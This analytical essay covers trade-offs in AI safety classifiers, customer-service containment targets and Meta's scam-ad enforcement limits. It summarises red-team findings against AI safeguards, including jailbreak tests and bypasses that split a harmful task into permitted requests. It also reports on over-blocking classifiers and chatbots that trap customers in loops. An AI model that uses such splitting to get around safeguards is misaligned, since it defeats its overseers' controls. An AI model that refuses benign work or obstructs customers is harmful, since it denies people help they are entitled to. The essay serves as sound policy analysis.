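- *High-risk dual use*, such as developing working attacks on software. Security professionals do this legitimately, but the classifiers should block it until Anthropic can tell who is asking.
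- *Low-risk dual use*, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin.
- *Benign uses*, such as debugging or installing updates, which the classifiers should allow but sometimes block.

At launch, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The published evidence about misses again came from attack tests. An outside programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Fable 5 complied with none of another outside tester's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

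Complaints came quickly. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, told the trade magazine CSO that the system rerouted his routine incident-response work. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model when asked what a prion is. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

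Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, defended the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that without the safeguards, Anthropic would not have released the model to the public, and users would have had Opus for every request instead of for some. This is a good argument for launching with a wide margin, but a weaker one for keeping it. He accepts this, since he also wants Anthropic to bring fallbacks down to 1% and then 0.1%.

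### What a session average hides

An overall fallback rate below 5% could hide a much higher rate among biologists. Suppose biologists and security workers account for 4% of sessions. If 90% of their sessions involve a fallback, and 1% of everyone else's do, the overall rate is only 4.6%, even though the model is nearly unusable for the people whose work it was supposed to advance.

Counting by session also matters because longer sessions are more likely to include a fallback. If each request has a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, a chat of ten requests has about a 1% chance of at least one fallback, and an AI agent's job of 500 requests has a 39% chance. Heloir Yan makes a similar point in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* about agents that work alone for eight hours. A session also counts only once, no matter how many of its requests fall back.

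Separate rates for each type of user or subject would show these differences. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by seconds0, tried to measure them from outside Anthropic by sending Fable 5 harmless exam questions grouped by academic subject, with Opus 4.8 as a comparison. It warns that its results describe only the time of the test, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

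### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that applied to people using it to develop competing advanced language models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage about it in the system card, the long safety report that accompanies a new model. Fable 5 would keep answering these users, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic would not tell the users, and the safeguard would not show up as a fallback.

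Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This average understates the effect on those organisations. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests.

After protests, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it. Hiding the original safeguard had let Anthropic target it more narrowly and release it quickly with few false positives, but the company now called this "the wrong tradeoff". LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reported that the visible classifier has to cover a wider range of requests, so it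 will flag more legitimate machine-learning work.

This episode shows a weakness in any target for blocks or fallbacks, because secretly degraded answers would not count towards it. Users also cannot report a false positive if they do not know that a safeguard has affected them, so complaints would stay low even if false positives were common.

### A bypass makes the classifier stricter

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company changed before restoring general access to Fable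 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique and does not measure how many other harmful requests the classifier misses.

By Anthropic's own account, the safety benefit was small. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work that fell inside the safety margin. Ordinary programmers faced more false positives so that Anthropic could close a gap it did not consider dangerous. Government pressure made the safeguard stricter in this case, whereas pressure from users usually makes safeguards looser.

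### Fewer fallbacks in August and September

On 7 August Anthropic announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had consulted experts, rewritten the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology would now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

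Anthropic describes this change both as a classifier that draws finer distinctions and as a boundary that moved to allow more, but its figures do not separate the two effects. It gives no rate for misses, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the 85% cut came with more misses or whether all the newly allowed requests were harmless.

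Here too, the average doesn't show how unevenly the burden falls on users. A patient asking about a blood test might see nearly all fallbacks disappear, while a virologist might see almost no change.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of Claude Code about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model search source code for security flaws. The policy still forbids developing ways to exploit those flaws and searching compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have than the source code. The announcement also describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is not equivalent, because the old rules were meant to block some of the requests that are now allowed.

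The accompanying *System Card* (2026) reports more about both kinds of error than the August announcement did. The classifiers flagged essentially every example in a test set of harmful cybersecurity requests. They blocked far less purely defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Against an automated attacker allowed 400 attempts per task, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. These results suggest that Anthropic reduced false positives without missing many more of the uses it still prohibits.

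A classifier may catch everything in a test set because the test is easy, and such a test cannot detect further improvement. For another comparison, Anthropic drew examples of searches for software flaws from traffic that its own monitoring probes had flagged, so the examples would exclude any searches the probes missed. Testing on traffic that scored below the probes' threshold would avoid this problem.

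An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 without producing a complete working exploit from it alone. It reported 11 possible bypasses, 10 of which involved splitting a task into smaller requests that the rules allowed. Changing the threshold for single requests would do little to stop such bypasses, because each request is harmless by itself.

Finding such patterns requires records of past conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. With Fable 5.1, it began letting eligible business customers opt out. A planned replacement will store the data on the customer's own cloud systems, and the customer will do any human review by default. This protects confidential data but may make Anthropic rely more on its customers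 to find what its classifiers missed.

These announcements attribute the changes to user complaints and a wish to make the model's abilities more widely available. They do not give a maximum rate of blocks or fallbacks, though the company may have had such limits internally, as it did for the 2025 classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the earlier system's 0.38% refusal rate and extra computing cost had limited how practical it was to deploy. The Fable record therefore shows that the developer adjusted its safeguards under pressure from several directions, but not that a numerical cap caused any of the adjustments.

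### Verified access

A developer can also loosen safeguards for some users without changing the general threshold. Anthropic let some users bypass its classifiers under an earlier safeguards plan. It now has a Cyber Verification Program for security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Vetted biologists can use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. Its other safeguards stay in place.

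A higher threshold for verified users makes sense if fewer of their requests are harmful. In the earlier worked example, a company that considers a miss 36 times as bad as a false positive should block requests that score at least 1.5 when 1% of requests are harmful. If only 0.1% of verified users' requests are harmful, the same weighting puts their threshold at about 2.66. The system then blocks 0.4% of their harmless requests instead of 6.7%, and other users' thresholds don't have to rise.

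This works only if verification screens out people who intend harm. Anyone who passes the checks, or steals a verified account, faces a weaker safeguard. Verification also excludes legitimate users who cannot easily prove who they are or who live where access is not offered. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the biology programme had just enrolled its first participants. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had expanded both programmes, while the new general-access model kept strong safeguards in both fields.

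### Google, OpenAI and the filters that customers set

Google has adopted a similar design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Earlier probes worked on short inputs but became unreliable on long ones, which matters for a product whose users paste in whole documents or codebases. New designs and more varied training data reduced the problem. Combining a probe with a language model as a second classifier gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Google applied the findings in public versions of Gemini. The results come from test sets, so they don't show how much live traffic Gemini blocked before and after that change.

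OpenAI has been more open about loosening a policy. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He also planned to allow erotica for verified adults, again using verification instead of loosening the rule for everyone. He gave users' experience as the reason, not a refusal target. His post included no figures for wrongful refusals or harmful answers, so readers could not check whether the relaxation was safe.

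Businesses that build on these companies' models often use a default filter setting they didn't actively choose. Google's documentation for the Gemini API, which gives developers access to its models, lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. These filters are off by default for the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models, but the models' own training and some fixed protections, such as those for child safety, still apply. Azure's filters are on by default, while Bedrock applies them only if the customer sets them up.

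A company that moves its chatbot from Azure to the Gemini API and leaves the default settings unchanged could therefore lose a layer of filtering. Its block rate would fall, and a manager with a target for reducing blocks would see an improvement, although nobody at the company had decided to accept more harm.

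## Customer service: targets for keeping conversations away from staff

Customer service departments limit escalation more directly than most other deployers, usually through a target for the containment rate:

containment rate = conversations that end without reaching a person ÷ all conversations.

Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 1,000 conversations, and 750 of the customers never reach a person. The containment rate is 75%. But if 200 of those 750 gave up, the agent resolved only 550 cases, a resolution rate of 55%. The shop can calculate the containment rate from its logs, but to calculate the resolution rate it has to find out what happened to the customers who stopped replying.

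Estimates of how many customers give up come from the industry. *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate* (Lazzaro, 2026), an article for the AI-agent seller Ada, cites a figure from Simplr, another chatbot company. Simplr found that in up to 20% of the conversations it counted as contained, the customer left because the bot was no help.

Like any cap on totals, a containment target turns away genuine cases when their number rises. If 300 of every 1,000 customers who contact a bank during a wave of scams need a person, meeting an 80% target leaves at least 100 of them without one, however well the AI agent sorts the cases.

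### How the target changes the system

A company can raise containment by answering more questions or by making staff harder to reach. The table compares two changes to the shop's agent. In the first, the agent tries one more answer before it offers to transfer the customer to staff. Of the 250 customers who would have reached staff, suppose that 25 get what they need and 75 give up. In the second, the shop connects the agent to its delivery records, so the agent can answer 100 late-parcel questions that used to go to staff. The last column counts every case that reaches staff as solved.

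| Version of the agent | Reach a person | Containment rate | Resolved by the agent | Give up | Helped by agent or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 250 | 75% | 550 | 200 | 800 |
| One more attempt before offering a person | 150 | 85% | 575 | 275 | 725 |
| Access to delivery records | 150 | 85% | 650 | 200 | 800 |

Both changes raise containment to 85%, but the first leaves 75 more customers without help. The first is also much easier to make, since it may take only a sentence in the system prompt, and prompts can change a model's behaviour considerably, as the experiments on refusals showed. The shop could get a similar result by hiding the hand-off option in a menu, by removing refunds from the list of cases that go to staff, or by employing fewer staff so that more customers give up waiting.

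In Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a writer at CallMiner, which sells customer-service software, describes trying to cancel a subscription through a chatbot. The chatbot acknowledged that its records looked wrong but repeated the same explanation until the writer demanded a transfer. The writer guessed that the company was rewarding containment, though poor design could explain the loop just as well.

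Managers like the containment rate because they can easily convert it into money saved. In *Why AI Trained to Say "No" Is Failing Your Customers*, a sponsored interview with Willing (2026), Steve Blood of Five9, another software seller, gives the usual calculation. A company that contains 100,000 inquiries a week, at €5 each, saves €26 million a year. This assumes staff never hear from those customers again. If 200 of every 750 give up and phone later, as they might in the shop example, the saving falls to about €19 million. Blood says a website team can report 80% containment while the contact centre takes the resulting calls, and companies often fail to connect the two.

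CallMiner compares containment to average handle time, an older target for keeping phone calls short. CallMiner says managers earned bonuses for low handle times, and staff responded by rushing customers, cutting off complicated calls and avoiding escalations. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a bonus for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one.

### Paying only for resolved conversations

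Some contracts give the vendor a stake in containment too. Under *pay-per-resolution* pricing, the deployer pays a fee for each conversation that the AI agent resolves, and usually nothing when a person takes over. It is one form of outcome-based pricing, which 18.7% of enterprises used in the first half of 2026, according to a survey of 830 software buyers in Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?*

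The vendor's income depends on what counts as resolved, and the difficult case is a customer who stops replying. Fin, an AI agent sold by the software company Intercom, counts a resolution if the customer confirms that the answer helped or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Salesforce advertises its Help Agent with the line "you only pay when it works". Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the detailed rules, obtained from a Salesforce executive. A conversation counts as resolved if it has at least two turns of messages, the customer's final feedback is "not explicitly negative", and the customer either did not escalate to a person or ended with explicitly positive feedback. A conversation can therefore count as resolved even if the customer leaves without giving feedback. Zendesk introduced a stricter test in May 2026, in which a language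 model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent solved the problem. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* states that "if the conversation is unresolved, in most cases, there's no charge", and that Sierra and each client agree on the criteria.

| Vendor | Fee per resolution | Customer who goes silent | Conversation passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Resolved after 24 hours, if the agent had given an answer | Free, unless the deployer built the hand-off into a set procedure |
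| Salesforce | $2 | Resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone, if both sides had exchanged enough messages | Free, unless the customer's final feedback is explicitly positive |
| Zendesk | Drawn from a paid allowance | Resolved after 72 hours, if the language model agrees; otherwise free | Free |
| Sierra | Agreed with each client | Agreed with each client | Free "in most cases" |

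Fin confirms that it charges when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, though it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Sher writes in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation can count as resolved even when the customer has asked for a person, if the system first asks for more details and the customer doesn't supply them. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the Salesforce executive replied that the company cannot see why customers leave.

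Zendesk's check should catch some of these cases, but the language model has access only to the conversation, so it cannot verify that a promised refund arrived. Zendesk's earlier rules also combined 72 hours of silence with a simpler AI check. Under those rules, one client reported in a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* that about 30% of the 100 tickets it had checked had not really been resolved automatically.

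If the shop used Fin, it would pay about $743 in fees for its 750 contained conversations, including $198 for the 200 customers who gave up after an answer. The vendor would lose that $198 if it made staff easier to reach and all 200 asked for a person. Sierra's incentives are aligned with its clients', as it says, when the agent can solve the problem. But where a customer's silence counts as success, a vendor earns more from a customer who gives up than from one who reaches a person.

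The shop has more money at stake than the vendor. *The containment trap* (Iqbal, 2026), written for Parloa, a vendor, puts the cost of a conversation with staff at around $5 to $8. Handing over those 200 customers would cost the shop $1,000 to $1,600 and save it only $198 in fees. A different contract would remove the vendor's incentive to avoid handovers but not the shop's larger one. But the shop has a reason to help customers that the vendor lacks, because it loses future sales when they leave angry.

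Fin's terms partly address the problem by charging $0.99 for hand-offs that the deployer builds into a procedure, so the vendor loses no revenue on them. Hand-offs under the deployer's general escalation rules are still free. None of these terms is evidence that a vendor has made its agent resist transfers, and clients who noticed such resistance might cancel.

### What customers report

The best independent account of customers who could not reach a person is *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 review of complaints about financial companies' chatbots by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. It found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and estimated that 37% of the population had dealt with one in 2022. Customers described "doom loops", in which the chatbot kept giving unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person. One customer with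 a credit card payment due that day expected a late fee because the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles. Others could not get past long waits for staff.

The CFPB also warned that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. A dispute worded differently may then never reach someone who could investigate it. This is a miss in the sense used for filters, but it would look like a success because it keeps the escalation rate low.

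The regulator suggested that some companies may choose automation because machines may be less likely than people to waive fees. But it did not establish that containment targets caused the loops, and complaints cannot show how common the loops were. In 2023, much of the industry still used simple chatbots with preset replies. Today's AI agents understand far more, so fewer customers may get stuck because the system cannot follow them. But a better model does not help customers if the company has told it not to transfer them to staff.

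Surveys find widespread dislike of automated service, although companies in the industry paid for some of them. Tangermann's *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,001 US adults that Parloa commissioned. More than half said they had tried to get around a chatbot, and only 13.6% trusted an AI with complex requests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately.

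Callers in Riverside, California, made a choice similar to the one people report to pollsters. The city added an optional AI service to its 311 line for non-emergency requests, and 93% of callers choose a person instead, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). Some of them may have turned down an assistant that could have answered at once.

### When high containment serves customers

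Many transfers are avoidable, since a customer who wants to know where a parcel is gains nothing from waiting for a person to look it up. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots can handle large volumes of routine inquiries quickly and around the clock, although it also describes customers caught in "chatbot purgatory". The CFPB also thought chatbots could be useful for basic questions. In Parloa's poll, 85% of respondents said they would be at least somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

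Customers who need a person also benefit when an AI agent takes the routine questions, because the queue is shorter. In the shop example, giving the agent access to delivery records frees staff from 100 conversations without leaving anyone worse off. A containment target can lead a company to make such improvements if managers cannot meet it more easily by obstructing transfers.

Most of the evidence on how often AI agents succeed comes from vendors' statements. Salesforce reports that its agent has handled 4.3 million inquiries on the company's help site and resolved 70% of them. If Salesforce counted resolutions by its billing rules, the 70% includes some customers who left without saying whether the answer helped. Iqbal describes an AI agent finishing in 3.5 minutes a task that took staff 8 minutes, but as an illustration rather than a measured result.

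The right containment rate also depends on the business. My AskAI's *What is Containment Rate?* (2026), from another seller of AI agents, compares two of its clients. The AI resolves 26% of cases at Sofar Sounds, which chose to send most inquiries to staff, and 80% at TravelJoy, yet customer satisfaction is almost the same, at 85% and 86%. My AskAI selected these examples and supplied the figures itself, but they illustrate why an 80% target copied from one company could be harmful at another. My AskAI treats a very high rate in finance or healthcare as a warning sign, and Blood says that fraud and billing disputes often need human reassurance.

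The timing of a transfer also matters. In the Alibaba experiment, customers gave low ratings after transfers triggered by frustration, perhaps partly because they were already unhappy. Still, a company that waits for signs of frustration before transferring customers will reach many of them late.

### Rights to reach a person

Some US lawmakers have begun to limit how far companies can keep customers away from staff. California passed a law in October 2025 requiring food delivery platforms such as Uber Eats and DoorDash to let customers promptly reach a person when automation cannot resolve their problem, according to Customer Experience Dive.

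A broader California law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, these businesses must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. They must also try to keep each customer's total wait to an hour. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law gives customers no right to sue. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are exempt.

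The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) and other business groups opposed the bill, arguing that it would raise costs and might make service worse. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected to an earlier version that gave companies only five minutes. Under the more flexible final law, a company meets the good-faith requirement by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply.

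AB 1609 protects customers who ask for a person. It doesn't require an AI agent to offer one or to recognise that a customer needs one, so it would help the shop's 200 silent customers only if they thought to ask. A company can also keep its containment target, although the target will be harder to meet by ignoring requests for a person.

There is no equivalent federal law. Two US senators proposed a bill in 2025 that would require a transfer to a US-based call centre at a customer's request, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee says federal efforts have so far been unsuccessful. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, criticises the federal government for leaving some consumers stuck in chat loops while states act.

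New York City has proposed rules that would also change what companies measure. According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a blog post by Chatbots Behaving Badly, the city would presume that a business is acting deceptively if it offers no specified route to human help, unless it can show otherwise. Businesses would also have to count interactions with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. At the shop, some of the 200 customers who gave up would try again and be counted, but those who never came back would not. The required logs also would not show whether the staff member a customer finally reached had solved the problem.

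## Content moderation: Meta's limits on enforcement against scam advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, limited how much advertising revenue its fraud checks could cost, whereas customer service departments limit transfers to staff. Its automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. Banning an advertiser or removing an ad counts as a block, as the term is used for AI filters.

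In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on internal documents about Meta's enforcement against scam advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes later honoured and republished their stories. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. A narrower group, ads with clear signs of fraud, appeared about 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a newer figure.

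### A limit on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the allowance was about $135 million. The manager in charge told staff to be cautious, noting that the allowance covered both scam ads and "benign" ads blocked by mistake. Stone told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

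Correct and mistaken blocks both count against this allowance, so it caps total blocks in dollars rather than requests. The table compares it with a cap of the same size that counts only blocks of harmless ads. The comparison assumes that the team uses the whole allowance and that each blocked ad costs Meta what the ad would have earned.

| Share of blocked revenue that comes from scams | Scam revenue blocked if every block counts | Scam revenue blocked if only harmless ads count |
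|---|---|---|
| 80% | $108 million | $540 million |
| 90% | $122 million | $1,215 million |
| 95% | $128 million | $2,565 million |

If every blocked ad counts toward the limit, a team that raises its accuracy from 80% to 95% stops only $20 million more in scam advertising. The same improvement would let it stop nearly five times as much as before if only harmless ads blocked by mistake counted. Even a team that made no mistakes could block only $135 million of scam advertising under Meta's rule, about 4% of what Meta earned in six months from ads with clear signs of fraud. If scam advertising doubled, that share would fall to about 2%.

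The limit's real effect may have been milder. When Meta blocks an ad, another advertiser can buy the space, so the company may lose less than the ad would have earned. It is also unclear whether the limit covered routine removals or only new measures.

Because the limit is in dollars, blocking a large advertiser also uses up more of it than blocking a small one. In 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that together had brought in $67 million a month. At face value, losing that revenue would have used up the six-month allowance in about two months. Meta removed them anyway, which is consistent with Stone's statement that the limit was not a hard one, although Meta may not have counted the lost revenue towards it.

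### Bans, strikes and higher prices

Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. If those predictions were accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent were frauds, and Meta would have banned none of them based on that rating. A 95% threshold is right under Elkan's cost rule only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one in place.

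A ban can cut an honest business off from its customers, which is a good reason to require more certainty before banning an advertiser than before removing a single ad. The cost rule also leaves out the options between banning an advertiser and leaving it alone. Meta could, for example, have checked the identity of an advertiser it rated 90% likely to be fraudulent, which would inconvenience an honest business far less than a ban.

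Meta was also lenient with advertisers it had already caught, especially large ones. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 strikes and stayed active. This policy protects revenue, but Reuters describes no document linking the strike rules to the 0.15% limit.

In 2024, Meta introduced "penalty bids" for suspected scammers below the 95% threshold. Advertisers compete for space in an automated auction, and the policy makes suspected scammers pay more to win. If an honest rival bids $10 and Meta imposes a 50% penalty, a suspected scammer has to pay more than $15 for the same space. Suspected scammers win fewer auctions, so fewer people see their ads, but Meta earns more from each ad that still runs.

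Stone said the penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He added that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall advertising revenue. If so, the penalties reduced harm without making Meta money. However, the most profitable scams can best afford to pay them. Meta raised its prices for Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers, after finding that more than half of the company's ads broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta later cut ties with the company.

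Unlike the referrals that Rava and Gang propose for uncertain cases, a penalty bid changes the price without anyone finding out whether the advertiser is a fraud.

### Flagged ads and ignored reports

When Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of the 11 large agencies that sell most of its advertising in China, the ad stayed up until a member of staff had reviewed it. If staff were busy, the review could take days or never happen. For other advertisers, the systems often shut down flagged ads immediately.

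Meta called this arrangement "mistake prevention", and it probably did spare some honest advertisers. But it also meant that scam ads were missed whenever there were too few reviewers. Employees wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to reach a huge audience. The ads could defraud people while they waited for review, whereas an AI coding agent that waits for approval does no harm in the meantime.

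In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Staff hoped to reduce that share to no more than 75%. At 75%, Meta would have acted on about 25,000 valid reports a week instead of about 4,000, but would still have ignored or wrongly rejected about 75,000. These reports concerned messages, so they do not measure how Meta handled complaints about ads.

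Users can lose money when Meta ignores reports of a scam. In a case from October 2024, a hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She estimated that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports. Before Meta took the account down, a former colleague lost C$40,000 and at least four other military colleagues also lost money.

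Stone said that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025 by the time of the November story. Reports may have fallen because people saw fewer scams, or because people stopped reporting them after learning that Meta rarely responds.

Meta's definition of a scam also affected its figures. In late 2024, police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules, and that the rest, which included ads for fake concert tickets and false job offers in the names of large technology companies, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A measurement based on Meta's written policy would not count such ads as misses.

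### The team that cut banned ads from China

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can still buy ads on them aimed at people abroad. These ads brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special enforcement team, and by the end of the year the share had fallen to 9%.

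At 2024's level of sales, that drop of ten percentage points is worth about $920 million over six months, nearly seven times the $135 million that the vetting team was allowed to cost Meta in the first half of 2025. Other ads may have replaced some of the lost revenue, but a team that treated the 0.15% limit as firm would still have struggled to achieve a reduction that large.

Meta then disbanded the China team. A document from late 2024 attributes a pause in the team's work to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had looked effective in internal tests. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16% of Meta's revenue from China. Because Meta changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from disbanding the team.

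Stone gave a different account, telling Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. He said Zuckerberg's instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Stone also said Meta's teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud and scams. Moving staff to where they can prevent the most harm is reasonable, but Stone's replies include no figures showing that other countries benefited.

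Later documents mention revenue more directly. In February 2025 managers stopped trying to bring Chinese ads to the standard of ads from other countries and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. In May staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had bought $28 million of banned ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with the partner protections. An employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague replied that it would not because "the revenue impact is too high".

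The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts that had bought $2.8 million of the banned ads, a tenth of the total. It first wanted to confirm that colleagues responsible for advertising growth did not object. Meta said these numbers were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts. Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that platforms could simply drop partners whose violation rates stay above a set level. The lost revenue would then come mainly from the partners responsible for the most banned advertising.

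### Limits and motives

The documents are good evidence that Meta set limits on enforcement. They state the certainty required for a ban, the size of the revenue allowance and the kinds of ads it covered. Stone disputed how binding the allowance was, but not that the figure existed. The documents are weaker evidence that the allowance reduced enforcement, because none of those Reuters describes shows that Meta chose the 95% threshold to stay within the allowance, or that it would have banned more advertisers without the allowance.

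Meta's motives are even harder to establish. In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that the scam ads with higher legal risk earned $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. The document also records that leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta also decided against verifying the identity of every advertiser, which it estimated would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue. In its own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, where the law requires verification, scam ads fell by as much as 29%.

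Other documents suggest that Meta did want to reduce fraud. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and to 5.8% in 2027. Managers congratulated employees who reduced scams. Meta probably wanted less fraud but limited how much revenue it was prepared to lose, and how quickly, to achieve that.

Taiwan's government threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Its systems then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, which recovered much of the revenue and moved the harm there.

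Several American authorities have since sued Meta. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs' *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company knowingly exposes users to fraud to increase engagement and revenue. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026) describes a similar case in California. The California complaint also alleges that Meta can adjust the flow of scam ads to hit revenue targets. Quartz (2026) quotes it as making this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. Meta responded that the case relies on reporting that "distorts our motives".

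These lawsuits add less evidence than one would expect from their number. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Rhode Island's October complaint draws on the same Reuters stories. The complaint therefore does not independently confirm their account of Meta's internal estimates.

*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published by the European Commission on 3 December after its own investigation, concludes that Meta did not properly assess the risk from scam ads, did too little to detect fake accounts that post them in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. The findings do not address why these safeguards were weak. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

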